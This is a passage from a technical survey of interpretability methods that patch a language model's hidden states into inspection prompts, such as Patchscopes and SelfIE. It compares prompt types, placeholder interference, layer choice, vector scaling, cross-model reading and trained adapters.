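A token identity prompt has the form "tok₁ → tok₁; tok₂ → tok₂; ...; tokₖ", and the researcher overwrites the state at the last token. Ghandeharioun and colleagues chose the tokens at random, along with a random k between 1 and 10. Because random tokens are unrelated to each other, repetition is the only pattern the model can continue.

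Despite the prompt's name, their main test of it looked at how early a model settles on its next token, which may happen well before the last layer.

1. They took a text from the Pile, a large collection of training text, and cut it off at a random point.
2. They ran the model on the text and saved the state at the last token after each layer.
3. They inserted each state into the token identity prompt, at the same layer it came from.
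4. They compared the reader's most probable token with the token that the model itself ranked highest at the end of its run on the text.

The share of texts on which the two tokens match is the precision@1. They also measured surprisal,

$$-\log p^{L}(\tilde t),$$

where $\tilde t$ is the reader's top token and $p^{L}$ is the model's actual output distribution. If the reader picks a token that the model considered almost as likely as its favourite, the surprisal is low, although precision@1 counts this as a failure.

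In a test on 2,000 texts with four models (LLaMA2 13B, Vicuna 13B, GPT-J 6B and Pythia 12B), the token identity prompt beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens on every model from layer 10 upwards. The reported gain was up to 98% in layers 18 to 22, presumably in relative terms. Every method did badly in the first ten layers, which is unsurprising because early layers are still combining the words of the text and there may not be a prediction to read yet. The tuned lens, whose corrections were fitted on another 10,000 texts, did slightly better than the rest in those layers.

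Patching may outperform the logit lens partly because it runs the layers after the source layer, which the lens skips, whatever the prompt. To separate this effect from the prompt's, Ghandeharioun and colleagues tried a prompt without examples, made up of padding tokens and a single ordinary token in the same position as in the source text. The reader still ran its remaining layers, but the results were worse overall, so the examples seem to help.

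The choice of examples mattered much less. Results on LLaMA2 13B were stable across five random sets, especially in the upper layers. The sets differed in length as well as content, so this is also weak evidence that the number of examples isn't critical.

A token identity prompt assumes almost nothing about what is in the state, but it yields only a token or a word. When the reader is a copy of the studied model and the state goes in at the layer it came from, the reader is largely finishing a computation the model had already started. Li and colleagues encountered this problem with a different prompt. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on facts about invented people, then gave it source prompts that listed a person's country and tastes and ended "Their name is". With "The person's name is x" as the inspection prompt, they recovered the full name in 15% to 19% of cases. In earlier trials without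 "Their name is" in the source prompt, they recovered none. The state seems to have been readable only when the model was about to output the name anyway, and Li and colleagues suggest that the logit lens may be a better tool for this.

### Attribute prompts

An attribute prompt is an unfinished phrase with the placeholder at the end. It needs no examples, because a phrase like "The largest city in Spain" already makes "is Madrid" a likely continuation.

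Ghandeharioun and colleagues compared attribute prompts with trained probes on the 12 relations (1,453 datapoints) that remained after they filtered the data for GPT-J. The table shows accuracy on six of these relations, averaged over source layers.

| Relation | Probe | Attribute prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Company's CEO | 5.0% | 47.8% |
| Country's currency | 17.7% | 51.0% |
| Phase of a substance | 73.8% | 91.9% |
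| Star's constellation | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| Athlete's playing position | 75.9% | 72.2% |
| Broader category of an object | 65.6% | 54.8% |

The attribute prompt was significantly better on six of the twelve relations and significantly worse on one, the category of an object. The other five showed no clear difference.

Some of the largest gaps reflect the probe's limits more than the prompt's strengths. Six of the relations had fewer than 40 datapoints, and most companies have different CEOs, so the probe usually can't give the right name for a company outside its training set. The probe scored zero on capitals and largest cities, and Ghandeharioun and colleagues left these relations out of the main comparison. The comparison is fairer when a few answers cover every item, as with phases and categories, where each method won once.

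The scoring rule also favours the prompt, because a patch gets a separate try at each insertion layer, while the probe gives only one answer for each state. A researcher who doesn't already know the answer cannot tell which layer's output is correct.

Li and colleagues tested how well repeated sampling works without any hidden state. They asked a model about the favourite board games of people they had invented, sampling one reply for each layer that a patch would have used. They counted an answer as correct if any of the replies was correct. Accuracy was 19%, compared with 27% with patching. They also found that a model given only the source text could match or beat patching on several of the original relations.

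Results also depend on the source layer. On seven of the eight tasks that Hussein and colleagues present, attribute prompts did better than probes in early layers, but probes did better in some later layers on four of the eight. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think late states shift towards the next token, which makes other attributes harder for the reader to extract.

### Description prompts

To get descriptions of people, places and things, Ghandeharioun and colleagues used the prompt "Syria: Country in the Middle East, Leonardo DiCaprio: American actor, Samsung ...", where "x" is a placeholder. They chose the three entities at random and took the descriptions from Wikipedia. After three names with descriptions, the model is likely to continue with a colon and a description of whatever is at "x".

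They ran Vicuna 13B on the 400 names from PopQA and inserted the state of each name's last token. For "Diana, Princess of Wales", the reader's output changed as follows over the first six layers:

| Layer | Output |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
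| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles" |

In successive layers, the state at "Wales" leads first to a description of Wales, then of a princess of Wales, and only at layer 6 of Diana. The model seems to process the name from its last word backwards. An attribute prompt would not have revealed this, because nobody would have thought to write one about the titles of queens consort.

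Parts of such an output may not come from the state. When Vicuna 13B read the layer-1 state of "Will Smith", it completed the name to "Smithsonian" and described the museum. Pythia 12B read its own state for the same name and described Smith & Wesson, the firearms manufacturer. The state at layer 1 probably holds little more than the token "Smith", which each model continued with a familiar name, so the output doesn't show that Vicuna associates Will Smith with museums.

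Ghandeharioun and colleagues scored the descriptions with RougeL, which measures how many words a text shares with a reference in the same order. The overlap with Wikipedia rose over the first five layers and then slowly fell, perhaps because of interference from the placeholder "x". RougeL penalises a correct description that uses different words, but they saw similar trends when they measured similarity in meaning.

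The descriptions also depend on which model reads the state. Vicuna 13B generally described states from Vicuna 7B better than Vicuna 7B itself did. In the Pythia family, however, the smaller model gave better descriptions than the larger one.

Li and colleagues tested where the knowledge in such descriptions comes from. They trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about invented people, and adapted the prompt so that each example paired a person's name with a fact such as their country. When the trained copy read its own states from the first ten layers, the right fact appeared in 19% to 35% of outputs. When the original model read the trained copy's states, the right fact appeared in 2% or 3% of outputs, no more often than when it read its own states for these names.

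The trained model had learned the facts, but a reader without those facts could not recover them from the model's states. As with Spain and Madrid, the states may only identify the person, and the reader would have to supply everything else.

Li and colleagues' version also shows how the examples affect the output. After descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, the reader generates a short encyclopedic phrase. After three names paired with countries, it generates a country, so the description prompt has in effect become an attribute prompt. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a single set of three examples for all 400 names, so their results don't show how much the descriptions depend on those examples. We can't infer this from the stability of token identity prompts, because the examples in those prompts have no shared meaning that could influence the output.

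### Question prompts

Chat models can repeat or summarise a passage when asked. Chen and colleagues replaced the passage with a hidden state. Their simplest prompt is a placeholder followed by "Please repeat the previous message".

In most of their experiments, they used a different version, with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat as both the studied model and the reader. The user's message consisted of five placeholders, which they overwrote with the same state, and they wrote the start of the model's reply as "Sure, I'll summarize your message:". This opening makes the reader less likely to generate a question about which message the user means, and makes a summary the natural continuation.

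Future Lens, a 2023 method for reading several upcoming tokens from one state, had already used similar prompts. According to Ghandeharioun and colleagues, these included "The multi-tokens present here are" and "Hello! Could you please tell me more about".

Chen and colleagues measured performance with TextWorld, a generator of text-based games. A typical source text describes a bedroom with a closed wooden door and a few actions by the player. They added the object's name, "wooden door", to the end of this text so that the state there could draw on everything before it. They then inserted that state and made the reader choose between "open" and "closed" by starting its reply with "Sure, allowing me to only respond by strictly choosing between", naming the two options in random order, and continuing with "I think the current state of" and the object's name.

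The reader was right on about 60% to 80% of 3,400 test samples, with higher accuracy for later source layers. Guessing would get half of them right, so 60% is poor and 80% is respectable for a method without training. This accuracy is about the same as that of a linear probe trained on 100 examples.

Smaller models did worse, mainly because they more often failed to follow the instruction. The 7-billion-parameter model chose neither option in 27% of its responses and the 13-billion-parameter model in 18%, compared with 4% for the largest. Among responses that chose an option, accuracy was similar for all three sizes. A low score on a question prompt may therefore reflect how well the reader follows instructions. Token identity and description prompts should be less affected, since they only require the reader to continue a pattern.

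The TextWorld question was very narrow. For the open request to summarise, Chen and colleagues mostly gave examples. In one, LLaMA worked on a physics question about glittery syrup, and the descriptions of its internal states mentioned glitter in early layers, then thickness, and eventually viscosity. This looks like a chain of reasoning, but the model writing the descriptions could also have inferred viscosity from syrup by itself.

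Chen and colleagues' editing experiments are better evidence that the descriptions are informative. In one, the source prompts instructed the model to treat humans as more important than aliens, and it did so in all 100 test scenarios. Chen and colleagues used the descriptions to find a state about ranking one species above the other and a state about equality. They then adjusted one layer so that it produced the second state instead of the first, and the model treated the species as equals in 96 scenarios. When they chose the states at random, the same procedure led to equal treatment in only one scenario. The descriptions must have carried some real information for the edit to work so much better than chance, though they could have been wrong in the details.

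In another experiment, they trained a layer to stop producing states whose descriptions mentioned harmful material. They used only one question, about how to make a Molotov cocktail, and LLaMA itself judged the descriptions. On 388 other harmful requests, an attack meant to make the model comply succeeded 4% of the time, down from 89% before the training. They did not report a comparison with random descriptions for this experiment, so the training may have made the model more cautious for other reasons.

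Chen and colleagues were aware that the reader adds things. If it writes "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", perhaps only "Mount Everest" came from the state and the rest followed from those two words. They proposed a relevancy score for each generated token $t_i$:

$$\text{relevancy}(t_i) = P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}, h) - P(t_i \mid I, t_{<i}).$$

Here $I$ is the inspection prompt, $t_{<i}$ is the text generated so far, and $h$ is the inserted state. The second term is the probability of the same token when the placeholder keeps its own state. As a made-up example, "Everest" might have a probability of 0.90 with the inserted state and 0.05 without it, for a score of 0.85. After "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", the word "attraction" might have a probability of 0.80 with the inserted state and 0.78 without it, for a score of 0.02.

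A high score shows that the inserted state made the word more likely. A low score is harder to interpret, because the state may contain information that is also easy to guess from the preceding words. For example, even if the state represented Everest as a tourist attraction, the score for "attraction" would probably be low.

### Narrow and open prompts

A narrow prompt is easy to score. The researcher can check whether the output contains "Madrid", and with two options the accuracy of guessing is known. But the researcher has to decide in advance what kind of answer to allow. A reader limited to "open" and "closed" can't output "locked", even if that is how the model represents the door. Worse, it will produce one of the two options even if the state has nothing to do with doors.

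One of Li and colleagues' examples shows this. The source text was "the reverse of the New Zealand fifty-cent coin" and the inspection prompt was "The official currency of x". The untrained reader continued the prompt with the United Arab Emirates and the dirham. The prompt leads into a country and then a currency, and the reader produced both in fluent English without mentioning New Zealand. A researcher who didn't know the source text couldn't have told from the output that it was wrong.

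An open prompt can turn up things the researcher did not think of, such as the title of the Princess of Wales. But almost any output is a possible answer, so the researcher needs another way to check whether it is right, such as measuring word overlap with a reference or using a second model as a judge. An open prompt also gives the reader more room to invent things.

Later tests suggest that untrained readers use this room a great deal. In one test in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to explain vectors for Wikipedia topics. An embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts end up close together, compared each explanation with the available topics. The right topic was the closest match for only 1.3% of the vectors, even with six tries at different insertion strengths, and it was among the closest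 hundred for 17%.

That is far better than chance with thousands of topics, but useless for reading a state whose content is unknown. With a learned transformation of the vector before insertion, the same frozen model ranked the right topic first for 94% of the vectors, so the prompt was not the main problem.

In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reran the methods of Ghandeharioun and colleagues and of Chen and colleagues on the same 1,560 short texts. For each text, the readers received the state at the last token and answered one question about the text's gist and one about a detail. A language model scored the answers against the text from 0 to 1.

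| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-Small-24B |
|---|---|---|
| Ghandeharioun and colleagues, untrained | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| Chen and colleagues, untrained | 0.120 | 0.044 |
| Karvonen and colleagues, trained | 0.423 | 0.496 |

These results are from each method's best layer. Both untrained methods answered at least 97% of the questions, so when they failed, it was almost always by giving a wrong answer rather than declining to answer.

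The test is especially hard for token identity and description prompts, which were never meant for questions about whole passages. The state at the last token of a 64-token text also may not contain the date of an awards ceremony mentioned at the start. But trained readers extracted much more information from the same kind of state, so missing information cannot fully explain the prompts' poor results.

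The reader can give a wrong answer even when the inserted state contains the right information. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* reports that *Faithful-Patchscopes* (2026) found that familiar word associations can override contextual information in the inserted state. Attribute prompts should be especially prone to this, since they work by making a familiar continuation likely. If a source text describes an unusual case, the reader may still give the usual answer.

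### Testing different wordings

Li and colleagues tested how much the results of attribute prompts depend on phrasing. For six of the relations from the earlier experiments, they had Claude Sonnet 4 write four harmless rewordings of each prompt. They also wrote two misleading versions by hand, each containing a wrong answer. One was tentative ("I think the official currency is the ..., but I'm not sure") and the other was firm ("The official currency must be the ...").

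They compared two readers, both using states from layer 15. The first was an untrained reader with a single inserted state, as in the work of Ghandeharioun and colleagues. The second, which they had fine-tuned to answer questions about states, received the states of all the source tokens.

The harmless rewordings lowered accuracy by 0.044 on average for the trained reader and by 0.014 for the untrained one. The untrained reader had much less accuracy to lose, so its smaller drop doesn't show that it is less sensitive to wording. In another experiment in the same paper, using the same source layer, the untrained reader averaged about 0.10 over the six relations and the trained reader about 0.61. If the wording test started from similar levels, the untrained reader lost around 15% of its accuracy and the trained reader around 7%.

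The averages also hide large differences between relations. For the relation between a food and its country, the prompt "The birthplace of origin for x" was changed to "The birthplace of x", which is better English and means the same thing to a human reader. This change reduced performance by as much as 60%.

For the New Zealand coin, the different wordings led to these outputs:

| Inspection prompt | Trained reader | Untrained reader |
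|---|---|---|
| "The official currency of x" | New Zealand fifty-cent coin | Dirham of the United Arab Emirates |
| "The monetary unit of x" | New Zealand dollar | Peso |
| "The legal tender of x" | Fifty-cent coin | A quiz question about attractive designs |
| "What is the official currency? x" | New Zealand dollar | Dominican peso |
| Tentative hint: forint | New Zealand dollar, not the forint | Saudi Arabia, no currency named |
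| Firm hint: shekel | Shekel | CFA franc |

This example uses one source text at one layer, whereas Li and colleagues normally combine several layers, but the two readers still respond differently to changes in wording. The trained reader names New Zealand under all the harmless wordings, though its answers vary between the coin and the dollar. The untrained reader names a new country or currency almost every time, which suggests that it gets very little from the state and fills in the rest from the prompt.

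The misleading versions caused more errors, especially in the trained reader. It rejected the tentative suggestion of the forint but agreed that the currency was "indeed the Shekel". Li and colleagues noticed that it was more likely to reject a wrong suggestion about a well-known entity, such as the United States, than about a less common one. If a researcher checks a suspicion by stating it in a question prompt, the reader may simply confirm it, most readily on subjects the researcher knows least about.

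Wording has also mattered in other settings. According to *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Singh and colleagues (2026) found that wording affected the results when they tested whether models can report on changes to their own states. In the Doc2LoRA experiment on scientific documents, an opening phrase worked better than a question.

Li and colleagues' test can't show whether unfinished phrases work better than questions, because their two prompts, "The official currency of x" and "What is the official currency? x", also differ in how they connect the placeholder to the rest of the text. In the unfinished phrase, the word "of" makes the connection, but in the question "x" comes after a complete sentence, so the reader has to infer that the question is about "x". A proper comparison would have to keep the placeholder in the same grammatical role, for instance by using the question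 "What is the official currency of x".

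## Where and how the hidden state is inserted

The same inspection prompt can work in one setup and fail in another. Ghandeharioun and colleagues used their description prompt to have Vicuna 13B describe hidden states from the name "Paris Hilton". With the state from layer 6, the model wrote "Socialite and television personality", but with the state from layer 7 it wrote "Placeholder for a variable or concept". Besides the wording, a researcher has to choose the placeholder, the source and insertion layers, the strength of the inserted vector, and the model that reads it.

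### Interference from the placeholder

The outputs for "Paris Hilton" start out like those for Diana and then go wrong:

| Layer | What the output describes |
|---|---|
| 1 | A type of pasta (from the token "ton") |
| 2–4 | The Hilton hotel company |
| 5–6 | Paris Hilton |
| 7 | "Placeholder for a variable or concept" |
| 8–9 | "Variable representing any number of things or concepts" |
| 10 | "x is a placeholder" |

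In this experiment, each state was inserted at the layer it came from. When the reader received the state from layer 7, it had already processed the letter "x" at that position in the layers below, and the patch did not erase those results. Attention in each layer reads the output of the layer beneath it. When the reader generates a later token, its attention therefore draws on states of the letter "x" in layers 1 to 7 and on the representation of Paris Hilton only from layer 8 onward. If the state is inserted later, more layers draw on the letter. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination.

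The first generated token avoids interference if the placeholder is the last token of the prompt, because the reader predicts that token from the inserted vector itself. Interference then begins with the second generated token. In a prompt like "The capital of x is", the word "is" draws on the states of "x" before the reader generates anything. Hussein and colleagues recommend patching at late positions to make interference less likely.

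The effect varies between names and models. Vicuna 13B still described Queen Victoria correctly at layer 10, but its output for James Bond at that layer was a mixture, "Variable representing the number of the film in the James Bond series". Ghandeharioun and colleagues marked no contamination in their six examples from Pythia 12B. They did not measure how common contamination is or determine why some models might be more prone to it.

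Because the source and insertion layers changed together, we can't tell from the outputs alone whether the state at layer 7 no longer represented Paris Hilton or "x" interfered with reading it. Inserting the same state at a lower layer would help distinguish these explanations. Hussein and colleagues did something similar in their version of the experiment, inserting the states from all 40 layers at the reader's first layer.

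Insertion at the embedding layer avoids the interference. The vector replaces the embedding of "x", so the reader never computes anything from the letter, and all the states that later tokens can use from that position derive from the inserted vector. But the early layers normally receive word embeddings, and a state from the middle of a model may look quite different. Some later methods train an adapter to convert the state.

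A more neutral placeholder might also help. *Prompt Compression via Activation Aggregation* (Ardoin, Einsele and colleagues, 2026) compares several placeholders, though its aim is to save computation. The method compresses an instruction such as "Given a country, return its capital" into one vector and inserts that vector before the name of a new country. The vector is a weighted sum of the instruction's hidden states, and a small trained network computes the weights. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy was 85.4% with the vector, 86.9% with the full instruction and 34.0% with neither.

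Their placeholder was the symbol that computers show for an unreadable character, which is unlikely to mean anything to the model. Other neutral tokens worked almost as well. Position mattered more, and accuracy fell as they inserted the vector further from the placeholder, towards either the start of the text or the answer. But they inserted it at layer 2, where few of the placeholder's own states remain visible, so the choice of token may matter more when the vector is inserted at a later layer.

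A noun may also have more than one token. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) read the states of all the noun's tokens and repeated the "x" in the inspection prompt as many times as needed.

### Choosing the two layers

For their attribute prompts, Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured the success rate for every pair of source layer and insertion layer. It was highest when both layers were in the early to middle part of the model. It was lower for late source layers and for late insertion layers. They blame the drop at late insertion layers on interference from the placeholder "x".

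Another plausible reason for the drop at late insertion layers is that the reader has few layers left to combine Spain with the words "largest city" and get Madrid. A better placeholder would reduce the interference but wouldn't give the reader more layers.

Hussein and colleagues offered these rules of thumb:

- If the reader is the studied model, start with the same layer for source and insertion.
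- For open-ended descriptions, consider inserting earlier than the source layer.
- Late insertion layers seem less useful in general.
- Prefer late positions in the prompt.

They based these rules on a few case studies and warned that more complicated inspection prompts might require many trials or knowledge of how information moves through the model.

Ardoin and colleagues' results fit the advice to insert early, but not the advice to start with equal layers. In a coarse search over layer pairs, they found that a source layer around 10 and an insertion layer around 4 worked best, and in a finer search they chose 12 and 2. They suggest that early insertion gives the model more layers to process the vector. They trained the weights separately for each pair and compared accuracy after one pass through the training data, so the best pair for an untrained patch could be different.

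Inserting a state at a late layer can be useful for testing whether it already leads to the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) takes states from a run in which a model reasons step by step, and inserts them into a run that asks for only the answer. Each state replaces the one at the final token of the prompt, at the layer it came from, so the prompt needs no placeholder. The model then writes its answer. For Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, the researchers used layers 27, 29 and 31. With so few layers left, the model can add little to the state before it produces the first token of the answer, and the prompt can do little to steer that token.

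Trying every combination of layers is expensive. A 40-layer model has 1,600 pairs, or 40 if both layers have to be the same. Gong, Yang and colleagues propose a score for choosing a single layer $l^*$ for both:

$$l^* = \arg\max_l \left[ w\,\mathrm{LD}_l + (1-w)\,\mathrm{GSA}_l \right].$$

Their source prompts give objects unusual properties, such as purple broccoli, and the inspection prompt asks whether the colour of "x" is green or purple. $\mathrm{LD}_l$ is the logit lens's score for "purple" minus its score for "green", which indicates whether the state represents the unusual colour yet. For $\mathrm{GSA}_l$, they train a probe to find the direction that represents the colour, then measure how closely that direction aligns with the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the inserted state would most increase the probability of "purple". This alignment indicates whether the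 colour information in the state can still affect the answer. They scale both measures to between 0 and 1 and set $w$ to 0.8, which worked best in their tests.

Both measures require knowing the right answer, so a researcher could use the score to tune a setup on known examples, but not to pick a layer for a state whose content is unknown.

Comparisons between layer settings can also be noisy. Li and colleagues needed 2,880 runs to test 15 source layers with all 32 insertion layers on six relations. When they reran the evaluation one job at a time instead of in parallel on separate processors, average accuracy rose from 0.38 to 0.49, so a smaller difference between two settings may mean little.

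### Layers in a two-step question

Ghandeharioun and colleagues also used patching to correct a model's answers. Their experiment shows the effect of the insertion layer when the prompt has no "x". They ran Vicuna 13B on the 46 two-step questions that passed their filter, such as the one about the CEO of the company that created Visual Basic Script.

1. They split the question into "The current CEO of" and "the company that created Visual Basic Script", and blocked attention between the parts.
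2. They read the state at the last token of the second part, which should by then represent Microsoft.
3. They inserted it at the word "of", at the end of the first part.
4. They let the model continue for up to 20 tokens and checked whether the name of the CEO appeared.

Hussein and colleagues call this patching backwards because the state moves to an earlier token of the same prompt. The model can use the whole first run to identify Microsoft, then start working out who its CEO is at the insertion layer.

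| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Plain question | 19.6% |
| With "Let's think step by step" | 35.7% |
| Patching | 50% |

These numbers overstate the advantage of patching. A question counted as solved if any pair of layers led to the right answer, so patching had up to 1,600 tries per question, while each of the other methods had one. The step-by-step condition was also limited to 20 tokens, which leaves little room for reasoning. No whole number of questions out of 46 gives its reported 35.7%, so that figure may come from a slightly smaller set. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present the experiment as a proof of concept and note that they used their knowledge of how the questions were built.

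Most of the successes came from insertion at layers 6 to 16, with almost any source layer, and patches did better on average when the insertion layer was no later than the source layer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues think late insertion fails because the model has already processed "The current CEO of" and can no longer take the company into account. These results support the idea that late insertion causes problems beyond interference from a stray letter. The sample is narrow, though, since 33 of the 46 questions start from a food's country of origin.

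### The strength of the inserted vector

An inserted vector's length, as well as its direction, affects what the reader does with it. The layer equations in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States* (2026) bring a vector to a standard scale before the attention part or the MLP processes it, but both parts add their output to the original, unscaled vector. If the inserted vector is very short, these additions outweigh it, and little of its direction is left after a few layers. If it is very long, they hardly change it, so the reader can do little to combine it with the prompt.

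A hidden state from the same layer of another run usually has a suitable length, but a state from a different layer, or a vector that isn't a hidden state, may not. For example, a sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to express each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large set. These directions, called features, have no natural length, so anyone who wants a model to explain one must choose a scale for it.

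Kharlapenko and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, inserted features at layer 2 in place of "X" in the question "What is the meaning of the word 'X'?". At low scales, the model gave contradictory explanations, probably because the signal was too weak. At high scales, it gave generic ones, such as "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". The best scale varied between features. They chose it as follows:

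1. They generated 32 explanations at scales from 0 to 200.
2. For each scale, they measured self-similarity, the cosine similarity between the original feature and the layer-16 state at the last token of the prompt. A high value suggests that the feature's information reached the place where the answer begins.
3. They also measured the entropy of the model's prediction for the first token of the answer, which is high when the model is unsure what to write.
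4. They normalised both measures, took a weighted difference and kept the three highest-ranked explanations.

Neither measure works well alone. Self-similarity keeps rising after the explanations have become generic. Entropy often dips at scales between 30 and 50, where the explanations tend to be best, but its lowest value is usually at a smaller scale, sometimes at zero. Unlike the layer score of Gong, Yang and colleagues, this method doesn't require the right answer.

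They tested it on features from layer 6 of Gemma 2B, using labels that GPT-3.5 had written from texts that strongly activate each feature. According to a Llama 70B judge, the explanations agreed with the labels for about 51% of features when all 32 counted, and for 54% with only the top three. The researchers then checked 100 disagreements by hand. On a lenient reading, only the model's own explanation was right in 33 cases and only the label in 9, but on a strict reading the counts were 20 and 21.

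The placeholder causes problems here too. A commenter on the post reported that explanations at high scales drifted towards letters of the alphabet, apparently because the "X" still influenced the model. The commenter found the results clearer with a special token for unrecognised text, but had also shortened the prompt, so the improvement may not come from the token.

*Superscopes* (Jacobi and Niv, 2025) multiplies a vector by a factor $\alpha$ before inserting it. The vector is mainly the output of a single MLP, which is the change that one layer makes to a state. This output usually gives nonsense when inserted unamplified. For the last token of "Red Hot Chili Peppers" at layer 5, the description was "Chemical Compound" with $\alpha = 3$, "Rock band" with $\alpha = 9$ and "Band from California" with $\alpha = 12$. Amplification can also help with whole states. At layer 4 of "Alexander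 the Great", the unamplified state produced a description of Barack Obama, and tripling it produced "Ancient Greek king". Without amplification, the right description first appeared at layer 6.

The evidence for amplification is thin. Most of it is selected examples with famous names, and trying several factors gives the method several chances to produce a fitting description. Jacobi and Niv choose the factor based on how close the output's meaning is, presumably to a known description, so their procedure would be hard to use on a state with unknown content. They also note that too large a factor distorts the vector.

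A simple control can separate the effect of length from that of direction. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, the researchers replace each successful patch with a vector of the same length that points partly or entirely in a random direction. For a state $h$ with direction $\hat h$, one can build such a vector as

$$h' = \lVert h \rVert \left( c\,\hat h + \sqrt{1-c^2}\;u \right),$$

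where $u$ is a random direction at right angles to $\hat h$ and $c$ is the cosine similarity to the original. With $c = 1$ this is the original patch, and with $c = 0$ only its length remains. If the answer survives at $c = 0$, it did not depend on what the state represented.

### Inserting a state into a different model

Ghandeharioun and colleagues used a larger model to read the hidden states of a smaller one from the same family. They fitted their affine maps by regression on pairs of states, one from each model, much as one fits a tuned lens.

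When the maps were tested with the token identity prompt, the larger model's top token matched the smaller model's own prediction in up to 70% of cases for Vicuna and 80% for Pythia at the best layer pairs. Insertion into an early layer of the larger model worked best, and pairs of corresponding layers did consistently better than neighbouring pairs. So a linear conversion preserves much of the information about the next token, at least between models with similar designs and training.

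Hussein and colleagues left open whether this would work across model families. Li and colleagues tested it by having Ministral-8B read states from Llama-3.1-8B. For the untrained method they fitted an affine map, and for the trained method they fine-tuned Ministral directly on Llama's states. Both methods used LatentQA, a dataset of questions and answers about hidden states. For Ministral, they tested only states from layer 15, inserted at the first layer.

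| Relation | Untrained, Llama reads | Untrained, Ministral reads | Trained, Llama reads | Trained, Ministral reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country's currency | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.00 |
| Food's country | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Athlete's position | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.66 | 0.05 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| Product's company | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Star's constellation | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.08 |

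The untrained columns are weak evidence about the effect of changing model family, because at these layers the method hardly worked even when Llama read its own states. The collapse of the trained reader is stronger evidence, because Ministral can do the task. It averaged 0.61 after the same kind of training on its own states. With Llama's states, it gave fluent but wrong answers. For a text about paella and the Balearic Islands, for example, it answered that the dish came from Japan.

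Some information did transfer from Llama to Ministral. On questions like those in its training data, the trained Ministral usually got the general topic right, so it may have learned to handle familiar questions without learning to read Llama's states in general. Li and colleagues say their training may have been inadequate, and they do not consider cross-family reading impossible. They also ask how to decide between two readers that describe the same state differently, a problem that better training might not solve.

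## Learned prompts and trained readers

A researcher who already knows what some hidden states contain can use them as training data and leave part of the prompt design to training. She can train vectors that replace words in the inspection prompt, a transformation that is applied to the state before it is inserted, or the model that reads the state.

### Soft prompts

A soft prompt is a short sequence of vectors that takes the place of word embeddings. The vectors come from training and need not correspond to any text. Pal and colleagues used one in Future Lens, their 2023 method for reading upcoming tokens. They kept the model frozen and adjusted only the soft prompt, so that the model would continue from the inserted state as it had continued the original text. More generally, given pairs of a state $h$ and a text $y$ that the reader should write, training looks for the vectors $p$ that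 maximise

$$\sum_{(h,y)} \log P(y \mid p, h).$$

Future Lens needs no human labels because the studied model supplies $y$. Morand and colleagues also used a soft prompt, consisting of a single vector, to recover names. A researcher can spot a leading word in a handwritten question, but nobody can read a soft prompt, so it may push the reader towards certain answers without anyone noticing.

### An adapter for a frozen model

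In *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, the words of the inspection prompt stay fixed and training changes the inserted vector. The prompt asks for the meaning of the placeholder, and the reply opens with "The meaning of", the placeholder, "is" and a quotation mark. The simplest adapter is

$$f(h) = \alpha h + b,$$

where $\alpha$ is one number and $b$ is a vector of the same length as $h$. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes 4,097 trained numbers. The result replaces the placeholder's embedding, and the model's own weights do not change.

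The training pairs came from material that interpretability researchers already had or could easily generate. One set paired each of the Wikipedia topic vectors with about 17 short descriptions by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Two others, Goodfire and Llama Scope, paired each sparse autoencoder feature with a label that a language model had written from texts that activate the feature.

On Wikipedia topics that the adapter had not seen, the right topic was the closest match for 79.4% of vectors, up from 1.3% without training. The 94% mentioned earlier comes from a much larger adapter, $f(h) = Wh + b$, with 16.8 million trained numbers. It does worse on other kinds of vectors, as the next table shows. For features, the model reads a description of the feature and writes short conversations to fit it. The hit rate is the share of these conversations in which the feature activates. Each method had six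 tries per vector.

| Training data | Adapter | Llama Scope hit rate | Goodfire hit rate | Wikipedia topic ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | $\alpha h + b$ | 46.1% | 52.1% | 8.7% |
| Goodfire | $\alpha h + b$ | 47.6% | 59.2% | 8.4% |
| Wikipedia | $\alpha h + b$ | 39.3% | 47.0% | 79.4% |
| Wikipedia | $Wh + b$ | 22.1% | 32.0% | 93.7% |
| None | Scaling only | 30.1% | 36.4% | 1.3% |
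| Original feature labels | – | 36.6% | 50.8% | – |

The large adapter trained on Wikipedia topics does worse on features than no training. It can treat every direction differently, and the topic vectors cover so few directions that it learned little about the rest. The small adapter can't specialise in this way. Even so, training on features gives under 9% on topics, so the training vectors should resemble the states the researcher wants to read.

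The adapter can also produce more accurate descriptions than the labels it was trained on. One Goodfire feature had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", with a hit rate of 2%. The trained reader described it as "Event listener and callback function definitions in code", with a hit rate of 100%. The researchers picked this example, but the trained reader also scores higher than the labels on average. Their explanation is that individual labels are noisy, but an adapter fitted to thousands of them learns the general relation between vectors and descriptions.

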